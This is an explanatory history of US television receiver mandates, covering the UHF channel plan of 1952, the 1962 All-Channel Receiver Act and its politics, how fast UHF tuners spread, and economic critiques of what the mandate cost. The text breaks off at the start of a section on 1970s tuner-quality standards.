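# Receiver-capability mandates: from the All-Channel Receiver Act to digital tuner rules

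## Television tuners, UHF stations and the coordination problem of the 1950s

A receiver-capability mandate is a law that requires manufacturers to make a device able to receive a particular signal, whether or not buyers want that ability. The United States has imposed two on television sets. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 led to a rule that every new set receive ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels as well as the older very-high-frequency (VHF) ones. Between 2004 and 2007, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and sets rules for receivers, phased in a requirement that sets include digital tuners. It has so far declined to impose a third mandate, for the newer broadcast standard ATSC 3.0. Proposals to require governance functions in every AI chip would impose the same kind of duty on chipmakers.

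The usual argument for a receiver mandate is that it breaks a deadlock. Viewers will not pay for a receiver if there are no stations to watch, and investors will not build stations that no one can receive. The first American mandate grew out of such a deadlock in the 1950s, when hundreds of UHF channels went unused while VHF stations prospered.

### What a tuner does

An antenna picks up every broadcast in range at once. The tuner selects one channel and passes its signal to the circuits that produce the picture and sound. It does this by mixing the incoming signals with an oscillation generated inside the set. Mixing two frequencies produces, among other things, their difference. If the oscillator runs a fixed distance above the wanted channel, that channel always comes out at the same intermediate frequency, and the rest of the set only has to amplify that one frequency. By the early 1950s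 the manufacturers' association had standardized on an intermediate frequency of 41.25 megahertz, which the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) used in planning the UHF channels. A set built to that standard needs an oscillator running at 529 megahertz to receive channel 16, whose sound signal is at 487.75 megahertz.

A VHF-only set could not receive UHF stations because its tuner could not produce the oscillator frequencies they required. The VHF band has twelve channels, numbered 2 to 13, in three blocks between 54 and 216 megahertz. The UHF band of 1952 had seventy, numbered 14 to 83, between 470 and 890 megahertz. A VHF tuner could tune its oscillator only to a frequency above each of the twelve VHF channels. The owner could buy a converter, which shifts a UHF channel down to a VHF one, and in many cases needed a new antenna too.

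### The channel plan of 1952

The FCC's first table of television channels, in 1945, used only VHF and covered 140 metropolitan markets. Stations soon interfered with one another, and in September 1948 the FCC stopped issuing construction permits while it worked out how far apart they had to be. It expected this to take a few months, but it was also holding hearings on color television, and the freeze lasted three and a half years. When it ended in April 1952, 108 commercial stations were on the air, all of them VHF, and the public had bought sets that received only VHF.

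The Sixth Report and Order, which ended the freeze, opened the seventy UHF channels and assigned channels to specific cities. Webbink's *The Impact of UHF Promotion* (1970) counts 2,002 station assignments, of which 1,433 (about 72 percent) were UHF. (The FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report* (1953), which includes the territories and possessions, counts 2,053.) Noncommercial educational stations, a class the FCC created in the same order, got 233 of the 2,002 assignments, including 162 on UHF.

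The FCC often gave one city both VHF and UHF channels, a practice it called intermixture. VHF signals travel farther, and the FCC's first priority was to bring at least one television service to every part of the country, so it spread the VHF channels over as many communities as it could. Two stations on the same VHF channel had to be at least 170 miles apart in the Northeast and much of the Midwest, and 220 miles apart along the Gulf coast. That left many cities with one or two VHF channels, and their other channels had to be UHF. The FCC allocated thirteen UHF stations and four VHF stations to the Connecticut and Rhode Island area, as Judge Prettyman recounted in a 1958 appeal over Hartford's channels.

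The FCC's plan depended on manufacturers building sets that could receive both VHF and UHF. The FCC conceded that UHF broadcasters would face economic trouble wherever VHF stations already operated, but thought it reasonable to assume that manufacturers would build such sets once the whole UHF band was open. It called the alternative, keeping the two bands in separate cities, a short-term view of the problem.

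Two of the four networks had warned against this. CBS told the FCC in 1949 that UHF stations in mixed cities would be at a serious competitive disadvantage. DuMont, the weakest network and the plan's most persistent opponent, predicted that viewers with VHF sets would not pay for adapters and new antennas, and that advertisers would prefer stations with an established audience. It submitted its own national plan, which avoided intermixture almost everywhere. A later version accepted some intermixture but gave at least four VHF channels to as many large markets as possible. The FCC replied, in a passage printed in Broadcasting Telecasting (1952), that the great majority of communities would receive the same assignments under either plan. That is probably true, but a network's survival depended on the minority of large cities where the plans differed. DuMont left the network business in September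 1955.

FM radio, like UHF television, needed a receiver that people did not own, and it had struggled despite clear technical advantages over AM. *The Darkened Channels*, an unsigned 1962 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the FCC dismissed this precedent too readily. The FCC's answer was that FM had faced a mature competitor and UHF did not. According to the FCC's 1952 annual report, the number of commercial FM authorizations had fallen by 155, 133, 73 and 11 in four successive years, to 648.

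### UHF's decline, 1952 to 1962

UHF stations opened in a rush and then began to close. Webbink gives these counts of commercial stations on the air at the start of each year:

| Year | UHF | VHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 6 | 120 |
| 1954 | 121 | 233 |
| 1956 | 97 | 344 |
| 1958 | 84 | 411 |
| 1960 | 75 | 440 |
| 1962 | 83 | 458 |

The net figures leave out many of the closures, because new stations replaced some of those that shut down. According to *The Darkened Channels*, 55.2 percent of the UHF stations opened since 1952 had shut down by January 1960, compared with 2.3 percent of the VHF stations. In its *28th annual report* (1962), the FCC put the number of UHF closures at about a hundred and conceded that UHF had not lived up to expectations.

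The trouble started with the sets already in people's homes. *Cullum Testimony on UHF TV 1954* estimated that more than 20 million sets could not receive UHF and that converting them would cost the public about a billion dollars, or roughly $50 a set. UHF stations therefore began with a fraction of their rivals' potential audience and earned less from advertisers. Networks wanted the largest audience in each market, so they affiliated with VHF stations where they could, which took the most popular programs away from UHF. Viewers then had even less reason to buy a set that received UHF. Sponsor (1964), an advertising trade magazine, described much the same sequence: few sets, few viewers, weak programs and no sponsors.

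UHF stations did worse when they had more VHF competition. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, told a Senate subcommittee in 1954 that some UHF stations were doing well in communities with one VHF station, while those facing two or more were running heavy deficits. A purely technical defect in UHF would have hurt stations in both kinds of community. Competition also seems to have mattered in Fresno, California, where the VHF station earned far more in 1958 than its UHF competitors, even though UHF and VHF coverage were equal.

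Manufacturers responded to what buyers wanted. RCA, which made sets and transmitters and owned the NBC network, told a Senate committee in March 1956 that the extra cost of an all-channel black-and-white set had fallen from $50–60 to $25. By RCA's figures, reported in Broadcasting Telecasting (1956), all-channel sets made up 19.6 percent of the industry's output in 1953, 19.9 percent in 1954 and 15.2 percent in 1955. Television Digest (1955) gives a lower figure for 1954, about 17 percent. By the first half of 1961, according to the FCC, the share was 5.28 percent. Cost alone cannot explain this decline, since the price premium had fallen by half or more. The tuner was becoming less useful as UHF stations closed.

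RCA had strong reason to want UHF to succeed. The all-channel share of its black-and-white sets was 40 percent above the average for the rest of the industry, and until then all its color sets had been all-channel. But its witness told the senators that competition now required the company to plan VHF-only color sets too. If buyers behaved as they had with black-and-white, VHF-only sets would make up about four-fifths of its color output.

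No manufacturer could afford to stop making VHF-only sets alone, so in 1954 a Senate subcommittee planned a conference at which all of them might agree to stop. Television Digest (1954) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Potter, first wrote to the Justice Department for assurance that the meeting would be lawful under the antitrust laws. An agreement among competitors to withdraw the cheaper product looks much like a cartel. Early in 1955, Harry Plotkin, special counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed lifting the federal excise tax on all-channel sets, but only for manufacturers that made nothing else, according to Television Digest (1955). That April the committee called in UHF tuner makers and, five days later, set makers, as Television Digest (1955) noted. About 85 percent of the sets built that year still could not receive UHF.

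### The circle as a game

Economists call this situation a coordination failure, meaning that each party would gain if all moved, but none gains by moving first. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the $25 tuner.

In a hypothetical city, 100,000 households are each about to buy a television set. A UHF tuner adds $25 to the price and is worth $60 to a household over the life of the set if several UHF stations broadcast, but nothing if none do. A UHF station costs $400,000 a year to run and earns $10 a year for each household that can receive it, so it needs 40,000 households with UHF tuners to break even.

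| | Several UHF stations open | No UHF station opens |
|---|---|---|
| Every home buys a tuner | Each home gains $35; each station makes $600,000 a year | Each home loses $25 |
| No home buys a tuner | Each station loses $400,000 a year | Nobody gains or loses |

Two of the four outcomes are stable. If every home has a tuner and the stations are on the air, nobody wants to change. The same is true if no home has a tuner and there are no stations, even though the households together are $3.5 million worse off than they could be. In that second case, a household that buys a tuner by itself wastes $25, and a station that opens by itself loses $400,000 a year. A set maker that puts tuners in all its sets has to charge $25 more than its rivals for something its customers cannot use. RCA was in this position. In general, this trap can exist only if *v*₀ < *c* < *v*₁, where *c* is the cost of the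 tuner, *v*₀ is its value to a buyer when there are no UHF stations and *v*₁ is its value when there are several. The same problem among set makers, buyers and stations arose with digital broadcasting some forty years later.

In real cities, unlike this one, most homes already owned a set. Suppose a tenth of them replace it each year and, from some date, every new set has a UHF tuner. A station that opens after the first year of sales reaches 10,000 homes and loses $300,000 in its first year. It loses $200,000 in its second year and $100,000 in its third, and breaks even in its fourth. Someone has to cover that $600,000 even when everyone knows that the good outcome is coming. A law requiring tuners in new sets can change expectations immediately, but the audience grows only as fast as people replace their old sets.

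### Three reasons a feature may be missing

A coordination failure is one explanation for a missing feature, and the one most favorable to a mandate. Another is that people do not want the feature enough to pay for it. If several UHF stations in the example were worth only $15 to a household, perhaps because the VHF stations already carried everything most people wanted to watch, no buyer would pay $25 for the tuner even with every UHF channel in use. A law requiring the tuner would then cost each buyer a net $10.

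An externality is a benefit or cost that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. If each equipped home also brings $20 of benefit to others, because a larger audience keeps a local news or educational station on the air and the city is better governed or better taught, the total value of a tuner is $35 against a cost of $25. A mandate is then worthwhile for the city, although each buyer would still leave the tuner out if the law allowed it. The coordination game also has an external effect, since every tuner sold makes UHF stations more viable for everyone else, but in that game buyers want the tuner once the stations exist.

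A practical test of these explanations is to ask what would happen if the law lapsed after UHF stations were well established. If the problem was a coordination failure, buyers would keep choosing sets with the tuner, and the law would no longer be needed. If it was an externality, they would stop, and the law would have to stay. If there was simply too little demand for UHF, they would also stop, but few people besides the owners of UHF stations, whom set buyers had been subsidizing, would lose much.

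Some cities in the 1950s provided something close to this test without any law. In the Albany–Schenectady–Troy area, where two UHF stations and one VHF station were operating in 1957, 80 percent of television homes could receive UHF. In New Orleans the figure was between 60 and 75 percent, and dealers were selling only all-channel sets. Buyers in both places clearly thought the tuner was worth its price, and manufacturers supplied it. Both areas had few VHF stations, so a UHF tuner brought in programs that people could not otherwise see. The same tuner would have added much less in a city such as Los Angeles, to which the FCC had assigned seven VHF channels in 1945. The United States probably had a coordination failure in some markets and a lack of demand in others, and a national rule about sets would apply to both in the same way.

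According to RCA, UHF sets in 1956 still added more noise to the signal than VHF sets did, despite large improvements. The noise made a UHF tuner worth less to buyers even where there were UHF stations to watch. It may also have been a result of the coordination problem, since few firms will spend money perfecting a part that hardly anyone buys.

Some people also made the externality argument. The FCC wanted educational stations and local outlets for reasons beyond what any viewer would pay for them, and it had put most of the educational channels on UHF. At the start of 1962, only 19 educational UHF stations were on the air. It is hard to say how much benefit more of them would have brought, and nobody measured it at the time. Webbink complains that Congress never considered whether the public might be better off if the government did nothing for UHF.

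### The channel plan as the cause

In the game, VHF and UHF stations compete in the same city, which was the result of an FCC decision. *The Darkened Channels* argues that this intermixture was the main cause of UHF's failure and that the shortage of sets was largely a consequence of it. The FCC left the 108 existing stations in the VHF band, where they were already entrenched, and created too few sizable all-UHF cities to make a market for UHF equipment. Robert Jones, a commissioner who dissented in 1952, later wrote that the plan had been drawn to disturb the existing licensees as little as possible and had given each of them "a tremendous windfall."

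The engineering also drew complaints. A dissent from the order, reprinted in Broadcasting Telecasting, objected that the FCC had never said that its plan used the spectrum efficiently. In the same month, a Westinghouse engineer, Ralph Harmon, presented evidence that long-distance interference on UHF was worse than the FCC had assumed when it proposed its station spacings. Television Digest (1952) took this as a sign that UHF was getting less than a fair chance. Webbink objects to any fixed table of channels, arguing that it reserves channels for towns that may never support a station and keeps them from cities that could.

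The FCC moved some way toward this view. In June 1956 it concluded that the best long-range solution was to shift all television to UHF, but it set no date for doing so. According to the law review note, a firm date, far enough ahead for old sets to wear out, would have led buyers to demand all-channel sets and filled homes with them without legislation. As an interim measure, the FCC turned to deintermixture, the reassignment of channels to make a city all UHF or all VHF. It decided to make six cities all UHF and turned down petitions for twelve others, but it was inconsistent. In February 1957 it resolved to make the Albany area all UHF. Six months later it gave the area three VHF channels instead, although four in five homes there could receive UHF.

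The record of New Orleans and Albany supports this reading, at least in part. Where the channel plan left viewers dependent on UHF, the coordination problem between set buyers and stations largely resolved itself. But the alternatives had costs that their advocates tended to overlook. Cullum told the senators that only VHF could reach vast rural areas without a subsidy for a great many small stations. Moving the existing stations to UHF would have been expensive, though perhaps less so than one might expect. An FCC hearing examiner found that the VHF station in Bakersfield, California, would need about $428,000 to convert at full power. At that price, all 108 stations of 1952 could have moved for some $46 million. Converting the public's sets would have cost much more, and under an all-UHF system nearly every household with a television would have had to pay. Intermixture spared most households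 that expense, but the owners of UHF stations took the losses.

Both readings describe a coordination problem, but they differ on how to solve it. Deintermixture burdened VHF station owners and viewers in the affected cities, and both groups protested to their representatives. A rule about sets let VHF stations keep their channels and spread the cost, about $25 per set, across everyone who bought a new one. Congress chose to regulate sets in the spring of 1962.

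## The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 and what it changed

Representative Emanuel Celler argued in 1957 that UHF's main problem was the small number of sets able to receive it, and the FCC asked Congress in 1960 and again in 1961 for a law requiring UHF tuners. The bill began to advance only after the FCC had alarmed VHF station owners.

On July 27, 1961, the FCC issued three proposals together. It would make eight more cities all UHF. In eight others it would add a VHF channel, closer to existing stations on that channel than its own rules allowed. It would also ask Congress for power over receivers. Taking VHF channels away from some cities while adding them in others was an odd policy, which Krasnow (1982), in *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, attributes to how the commissioners voted. All seven wanted the receiver law, but they split four to three on deintermixture and could agree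 unanimously only on a package.

### The alternatives to a rule about sets

*Must We Have UHF-TV?* (Gilmore, 1962) describes a plan to make room for more stations by expanding the VHF band from 12 channels to 50. But the military used the neighboring frequencies, and in August 1960 the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization refused to release them. According to the FCC, the office cited national defense, security and expense.

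Another proposal was to move all television to UHF, which Commissioner Robert E. Lee favored. Every station would then have started with the same handicap. Gilmore suggested a deadline ten years ahead to give stations time to write off their transmitters. The FCC was meanwhile spending $2 million on an experimental station in New York, on channel 31, to test how well UHF worked in a large city. In results from the first hundred homes, VHF did slightly better, and Lee reported no significant difference within 25 miles. Every VHF station would have had to buy new equipment, and Webbink writes that Congress never considered the plan very seriously because of that cost. Lee later called it "an exercise in futility."

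The all-UHF plan also needed a UHF tuner in every home by the deadline, and a receiver law would have done much to meet that need. Broadcasters noticed the connection, and Frank Stanton of CBS said it made him nervous to hear the FCC talk about deintermixture and all-channel sets at the same time.

Deintermixture upset them most. The FCC had picked eight areas that each had a single commercial VHF station: Hartford, Connecticut; Madison, Wisconsin; Rockford and Champaign, Illinois; Erie, Pennsylvania; Binghamton, New York; Columbia, South Carolina; and Montgomery, Alabama. If that station had to move to UHF, local viewers would need UHF receivers or converters to keep watching it, and every UHF station in the area would gain an audience. The new plan would have taken channels from stations already on the air, whereas the plans of the mid-1950s had mostly concerned unused VHF channels.

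The owners of those stations would have to buy new transmitters and antennas. Viewers would have to buy a converter, about $23 for the model Gilmore recommended, and often a second antenna at $5 to $35. Viewers also worried that some stations would close and that the rest would send a weaker picture. All eight members of Connecticut's congressional delegation opposed the plan for Hartford. Broadcasting's *Is the FCC ready to take half a loaf?* (1962) reported that some twenty congressmen pleaded for the VHF channels in their districts at a House hearing in March 1962, and that many of them said large rural areas would lose television altogether.

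Their fears had a sound legal basis. The FCC had already ordered Bakersfield's VHF station to move to UHF, and the station's owner sued, arguing that the FCC could not take the channel without an evidentiary hearing. On July 19, 1962, a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could delete the channel by rulemaking if it waited for the station's current license to expire.

### The bargain

Senator John Pastore and Representative Oren Harris, who led the committees responsible for broadcasting, introduced the receiver bills. Pastore's subcommittee held hearings in late February 1962, and Harris's committee followed in early March. Much of the testimony at both sets of hearings was about deintermixture, which other bills before the House committee would have banned.

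Pastore advised Newton Minow, the FCC's chairman, to look for a compromise, and Harris proposed one in open session, asking whether the FCC would put off deintermixture for "five, six, or seven years" while it saw what all-channel sets did for UHF. Minow conferred hurriedly with three commissioners in the room, then told Harris that the principle sounded "very fruitful, very promising" and asked for time to consult the others. He would not accept a statutory ban on deintermixture because it would deny the FCC flexibility. Stanton wanted the ban but told the committee that a compromise was better than nothing. By the end of the hearing, most participants favored the receiver law, according to Broadcasting's *House group hears deintermixture pros, cons* (1962).

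On March 16 the FCC set out its side of the bargain in a letter to Harris. If Congress enacted the receiver law, the FCC thought it would be "inappropriate" to continue the eight deintermixture cases. Before trying deintermixture again, it would allow enough time to learn whether all-channel sets were achieving its aims, and would consult the committee. It made a possible exception for four areas, including Bakersfield, where older cases were under way. Lee later said that Congress "in effect made a deal with the Commission."

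Krasnow considers the threat of deintermixture the main reason the bill passed. The FCC traded deintermixture, which only four of its seven members supported, for a power that all seven wanted. Congressmen from the threatened districts saved their local stations. VHF owners might have preferred a simple ban on deintermixture, but the industry was on the defensive after the quiz-show scandals and Minow's attack on television as a "vast wasteland." It could hardly oppose every remedy for UHF.

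The House passed the bill 279 to 90 on May 2. The Senate approved its own version by voice vote in June, and President Kennedy signed the law on July 10, 1962. In May, Gilmore had written in Popular Electronics that the bill's prospects did not look too bright.

Some members of Congress disliked forcing people to buy a particular kind of set. The Electronic Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, warned that prices would rise. RCA and General Electric supported the bill anyway. RCA probably did so because a law would make its rivals add the same tuner and bear the same cost.

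Set buyers, who would pay for the bargain, had little part in making it. The hearings focused on which stations would keep their channels, and judging by accounts of them, nobody seems to have asked whether a UHF tuner would be worth its price to the average household. The bill may still have solved a coordination failure, but its passage does not show that Congress had identified one.

### The text and the first rule

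The manufacturers could not stop the bill, but they did get its wording changed. As introduced in the House, it would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for all television receivers. The trade association called this a blank check, and the House committee replaced it with a power to require that sets be capable of receiving every television frequency. Minow complained to Pastore that manufacturers could then ship sets that could barely receive UHF. The Senate committee added the word "adequately," so that the FCC could require sets to be capable of adequately receiving every frequency.

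In 1962, the U.S. Congress passed *Public Law 87-529*, which gave the FCC power to insist that every television set be "capable of adequately receiving" each frequency it had set aside for television. The Act did not itself require anyone to install a tuner, but it prohibited anyone from importing sets that broke the FCC's rule, or shipping them across state lines, for sale to the public. Trucking companies and other carriers were exempt, as were, in principle, sets built and sold within one state. The Act applies only to new sets and covers whatever frequencies the FCC allocates to television, without mentioning UHF.

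The FCC first kept its side of the bargain by closing the eight deintermixture cases on September 12, 1962, and it proposed the receiver rule the next day. It also dropped the plan for extra VHF channels, which existing VHF stations had opposed because of the interference. After conferring with manufacturers, it adopted the rule on November 21, requiring every new set to receive all 82 channels from April 30, 1964. Manufacturers designed their models a year ahead, so this date allowed them to make the change with the 1965 line. The share of new sets with UHF was already rising slightly and had reached 8.35 percent in the first half of 1962.

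By 1964 VHF broadcasters were among UHF's most active supporters. Lester Lindow, who ran an association made up mainly of VHF stations, told Sponsor that the reason was "enlightened self-interest." If UHF failed again, the FCC might return to squeezing in more VHF stations, or even to the all-UHF plan.

### How fast the tuners reached homes

A short formula describes how fast replacement brought the tuner into homes. Let *u*₀ be the share of television homes that have no UHF set when the rule takes effect. Suppose that each year a share *s* of those homes buys a new set, which by law has the tuner. After one year *u*₀(1 − *s*) of homes are still without UHF, and after *n* years

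*u*ₙ = *u*₀(1 − *s*)ⁿ

Each year removes the same fraction of the homes that remain, so the number of homes gained shrinks as time goes on.

According to Webbink, about 7 percent of homes had at least one UHF set in 1962, 9.6 percent in 1964 and 54.9 percent in 1969. The share of homes without one therefore roughly halved between 1964 and 1969, from 90.4 to 45.1 percent, a compound decline of about 13 percent a year.

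| Year | Homes with a UHF set, reported | Projected with *s* = 13 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 9.6% | starting point |
| 1965 | 15.8% | 21% |
| 1966 | 27.6% | 32% |
| 1967 | 42.1% | 40% |
| 1969 | 54.9% | fitted to match |
| 1980 | 95% | 90% |

Only the 1980 figure, from a trade yearbook that Krasnow cites, can be used to test the formula, because the formula was fitted to the 1964 and 1969 figures. It projects that about 10 percent of homes would be without UHF in 1980, but only 5 percent were. To fall from 45.1 percent in 1969 to 5 percent in 1980, the share had to shrink by about 18 percent a year.

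The most likely reason for the difference is that the formula treats an old set as no more likely to be replaced than a new one. By 1980 nearly all VHF-only sets would have been at least sixteen years old, and sets that old break down. The rate also varied in the early years, from only 7 percent between 1964 and 1965, when the rule was in force for part of the year, to 20 percent between 1966 and 1967, during a boom in color and portable sets. A single rate is accurate enough to estimate when half of homes will have a new feature, but not when the last few percent will.

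Sales are also a poor basis for estimating *s*, because many of the new sets went to homes that already had one with UHF, or to newly formed households. Americans bought about 55 million sets from 1964 through 1968, almost as many as the 57 million in use in 1962. Those 11 million sales a year would suggest a rate of 19 percent, yet 45 percent of homes still had no UHF set in 1969. Homes with a UHF set did not necessarily watch UHF either, since they might lack a suitable antenna and the early tuners were poor.

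### Stations and their profits

The United States had 88 commercial UHF stations in January 1964 and still had 88 a year later. The number began to grow in 1965, when about one home in six could receive UHF stations, and passed 180 by 1970.

| January | Commercial UHF | Commercial VHF | Educational UHF | Educational VHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 83 | 458 | 19 | 43 |
| 1964 | 88 | 476 | 32 | 53 |
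| 1966 | 99 | 486 | 49 | 65 |
| 1968 | 136 | 499 | 75 | 75 |
| 1970 | 182 | 508 | 105 | 77 |

UHF stations' profits changed little in the 1960s. As a group, the stations made small profits in three of the seven years from 1962 to 1968 and losses in the other four. Webbink reports that 43 stations (57.3 percent of all UHF stations) made a profit in 1962, 55 (65.5 percent) in 1965 and 53 (44.9 percent) in 1968. Only 13 stations earned more than $200,000 in 1968, up from three in 1962.

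Webbink concludes that larger potential audiences do not immediately bring larger profits. That is true, but the falling percentage of profitable stations exaggerates the failure. He reports that a new station loses money for its first one to three years, and about two-fifths of the UHF stations on the air in January 1969 had been added in the previous three years. An influx of new stations lowers the profitable share even if every older station is doing better.

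The pattern reversed in the 1970s, when profits improved and growth slowed. The share of UHF stations reporting a profit rose from 32 percent in 1970 to 66.3 percent in 1979, according to Krasnow. But the number of commercial UHF stations rose only from 182 in January 1970 to 220 in mid-1979, or about four a year, compared with nearly twenty a year in the late 1960s. By late 1981 there were 244, and the FCC was running out of unclaimed channels. In June of that year, only 206 of the country's 664 commercial UHF assignments were vacant and had no applicants, including only 55 of the 341 in the hundred largest markets.

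Independent stations, those without a network, still had the weakest finances and had long hoped for a fourth network. The United Network tried to fill that role in 1967 but soon collapsed. A study that Webbink cites predicted that even in 1980 there would be too few stations and viewers to support a fourth network. Fox, which relied heavily on UHF independents, eventually succeeded, but it began in 1986, 22 years after the receiver rule took effect, and much else about television had changed by then.

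### The Act, scarce channels and cable

Webbink doubts that the Act deserves much credit even for the stations of the 1960s. By 1970 anyone who wanted to open a station had little choice but UHF. The FCC's 1966 channel plan provided 551 commercial VHF assignments, and stations occupied 508 of them by January 1970. Stations also occupied 77 of the 107 educational VHF assignments. That left 73 VHF assignments unused nationwide, many of them presumably in places too small to support a station. The plan also had 408 unused commercial UHF assignments.

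The scarcity of VHF channels does not explain the timing, though. They had been scarce in the larger cities since the 1950s, and in 1962 Gilmore already described all but a handful as taken. The number of commercial UHF stations nevertheless stayed between 75 and 91 from 1958 until 1965, and started to climb just as the new sets reached homes. A shortage of VHF channels gives investors a reason to apply for UHF, but it does not give their stations viewers. John Serrao of Kaiser Broadcasting, which had invested heavily in UHF, said in 1965 that the company would not have entered the field without the all-channel law. An executive with UHF stations had an interest in praising the law, but Kaiser had also invested when most homes still could not receive UHF. Investing that early is consistent with the mandate breaking a deadlock, because investors act on the audience they expect.

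The record of the 1970s supports Webbink better. UHF sets spread from just over half of homes to nearly all, but few UHF stations opened. Something else was holding UHF back, perhaps a shortage of advertising or of programs that people wanted to watch. Krasnow's explanations for UHF's eventual recovery have little to do with tuners. VHF stations had become very expensive (one in Boston sold for $220 million in 1981), and advertisers who could not get time on VHF turned to UHF. Some UHF stations specialized in religion, sports or subscription programs. Others were in fast-growing southern cities that had been assigned few VHF channels in 1952.

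Cable television complicates the comparison further. Cable systems deliver UHF stations on channels that any set can tune, so subscribers do not need a UHF tuner. The Atlanta UHF station WTBS reached viewers across the country by sending its signal to cable systems via satellite. Cable also brought in distant stations that competed with local UHF stations, and in the 1960s the FCC worried mainly about this competition. Partly to protect UHF, it required a formal hearing before a cable system could bring outside signals into any of the hundred largest markets. Cable therefore explains little of UHF's growth before 1970 but probably much of its success ten years later.

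The Act's effect on educational stations is harder to find. Educational UHF stations had been increasing faster than educational VHF stations since 1959, and their growth did not clearly accelerate after 1964. The new tuners may have been necessary for people to watch these stations, but the stations' main problem was money. In May 1962, two months before the receiver law, Kennedy signed a law offering $32 million in matching grants for building educational stations. By one estimate in Webbink's study, that program supplied about 60 percent of the money spent on building educational television facilities between 1962 and 1966.

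The Act probably caused much of UHF's commercial growth between 1965 and 1970, but how much it contributed to UHF's later prosperity is much less certain.

Viewers gained less variety than the number of new stations suggests. The average market gained less than one station between 1960 and 1968, and most stations carried the programs of one of the three networks. A study of 59 markets sorted evening programs into twenty types, such as news, variety and sports. In any half hour, a viewer with one station had one type to choose from, a viewer with five stations had an average of 3.61, and a viewer with ten had an average of 6.05. One more educational station added more variety than two more commercial ones. Stations did not become more local either. A survey of 56 commercial stations found that they broadcast about sixteen hours of local programs a week in both 1962 and 1967.

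### What each new station cost

Webbink compared these results with the price of the tuners. Before the law, predictions of the added price ranged from $15 to $40 a set. The FCC announced in 1965 that prices had not risen, a claim Webbink attributed to a misunderstanding of the price index. He considered $10 a set a cautious estimate of the increase. Americans bought 55 million sets from 1964 through 1968, so by that estimate they paid at least $550 million for UHF tuners. Over the same period, by his count, 91 new UHF stations went on the air. That comes to about $6 million a station, at a time when a small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build and a color station $1 million to $2 million.

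The figure needs two corrections. First, Webbink assumes elsewhere in the study that about 10 percent of buyers would have chosen a UHF set even without the law. Excluding their tuners from the law's cost leaves 49.5 million sets and $495 million. Second, the sales cover five years, but the increase of 91 stations (48 commercial and 43 educational) covers only the four years from January 1964 to January 1968. By January 1969 the increase was 145 stations.

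A third adjustment goes the other way, because some of those stations would have opened without the law. From 1960 to 1964 the number of UHF stations of both kinds rose by 35, or nearly nine a year. At that pace, about 44 of the 145 would have opened anyway.

| Calculation | Cost of tuners | New stations | Cost per station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webbink's | $550 million | 91 | $6.0 million |
| Leaving out the 10 percent who would have bought UHF anyway | $495 million | 91 | $5.4 million |
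| Counting stations over the same five years as sales | $495 million | 145 | $3.4 million |
| Subtracting stations expected without the law | $495 million | 101 | $4.9 million |

The price of the tuner matters more than any of these. A staff director at the manufacturers' association said in 1965 that competition had kept the increase to $5 or $7 a set, if there was any. At $6 a set, the last line of the table falls to $2.9 million. But manufacturers may not have been able to pass on the full cost of parts and labor, so the tuner may have cost more to make than it added to the price of a set. Even with all these corrections, the law was a poor way to subsidize stations, because buyers still paid several times what a small station cost to build.

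The best reply to Webbink is that the tuners should be judged by their value to the households that owned them, rather than by the number of stations. A $10 tuner in a set that lasts about eight years costs $1.25 a year. If only half of all buyers ever lived within reach of a UHF station they wanted to watch, each of them would have had to value it at $2.50 a year to cover the cost of all the tuners, which is a small amount for a new television station. However, because the rule was national, households with no UHF station nearby also had to pay the $10 and got nothing for it.

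Including the years after 1968 might not help the law's defenders, because people kept buying tuners as more stations opened. If sales held at 12 million sets a year and nine in ten buyers would still have refused UHF, those unwilling buyers would have paid about $1.9 billion through 1981 for 286 additional stations, or $6.6 million per station. The nine-in-ten assumption is the weak point. If the Act broke a deadlock, more buyers would have chosen the tuner as stations opened, as they had in Albany, and the cost to unwilling buyers would have shrunk. Because the requirement stayed in force, nobody found out whether that happened.

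Webbink preferred to pay the stations directly. He suggested a grant of $300,000 a year to each new UHF station, with viewers free to buy tuners or not. The $495 million would have supported 330 stations for five years, far more than opened. Homes without tuners could not have received these stations, but stations that could survive a few lean years would have given those homes a reason to buy tuners. The subsidy would have addressed the same deadlock by supporting stations, without requiring anyone to buy a tuner in a city that had no UHF stations. Its political drawback was that Congress would have had to vote public money for commercial broadcasters every year, while the cost of the tuners never appeared in a federal budget.

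The largest cost, in his view, was the frequencies. He estimated that those used by commercial television were worth at least $290 million a year in 1966, by treating any profit above a 20 percent return as a payment for the channel. That method is of little use for valuing UHF, where most stations earned no such profit. The relevant loss is what other users could have done with the band. The armed forces and space scientists wanted it in 1962, and operators of mobile radios wanted it later. The FCC eventually gave channels 70 to 83 to mobile radio. But it had set the whole band aside for television in 1952, ten years before the Act, so the Act can be blamed only for making the space harder to take back.

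Webbink's argument about cable is stronger. A cable system could carry up to forty programs, and one study estimated that wiring a city of 100,000 homes for twenty channels would cost $60 a home, although another estimated $170 or more. The FCC held cable back to protect the UHF stations it had promoted, even though cable might have served viewers better, and the price of a television set does not include that loss to viewers.

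He wanted Congress to repeal the law and worried that it would spread. In March 1969 a speaker at a meeting of FM broadcasters proposed a similar requirement for radios. The FCC thought the existing rule did too little, and two months earlier it had proposed that manufacturers make UHF channels as easy to tune as VHF ones.

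## How well a required tuner must work: UHF standards in the 1970s

The all-channel rule required manufacturers to put a UHF tuner in every new set from 1964, but a cheap and rather poor one was enough to comply. On a set that received all 82 channels, viewers could still have to search for a UHF station on a dial with few numbers, and then get a snowy picture. A manufacturer that fitted a better tuner had to charge more than its rivals, and few buyers would notice the difference in a shop.

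Newton Minow had warned of poor UHF tuners when he asked the Senate to strengthen the 1962 bill. Judge Wald quotes his reasoning in *Electronic Industries Ass'n Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*, a 1980 case about tuner quality. Minow wrote that competition would ensure decent tuners if buyers wanted UHF badly from the start. While demand was weak, competition could make tuners worse, because a few firms might fit "a mere token UHF receiver component" and undercut their more conscientious rivals. At his urging, the Senate added the word "adequately" to the bill, and the FCC relied on that word to limit how much noise a UHF tuner could add. For several years the FCC had no rule on how easy the tuner should be to use.

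### Finding the station

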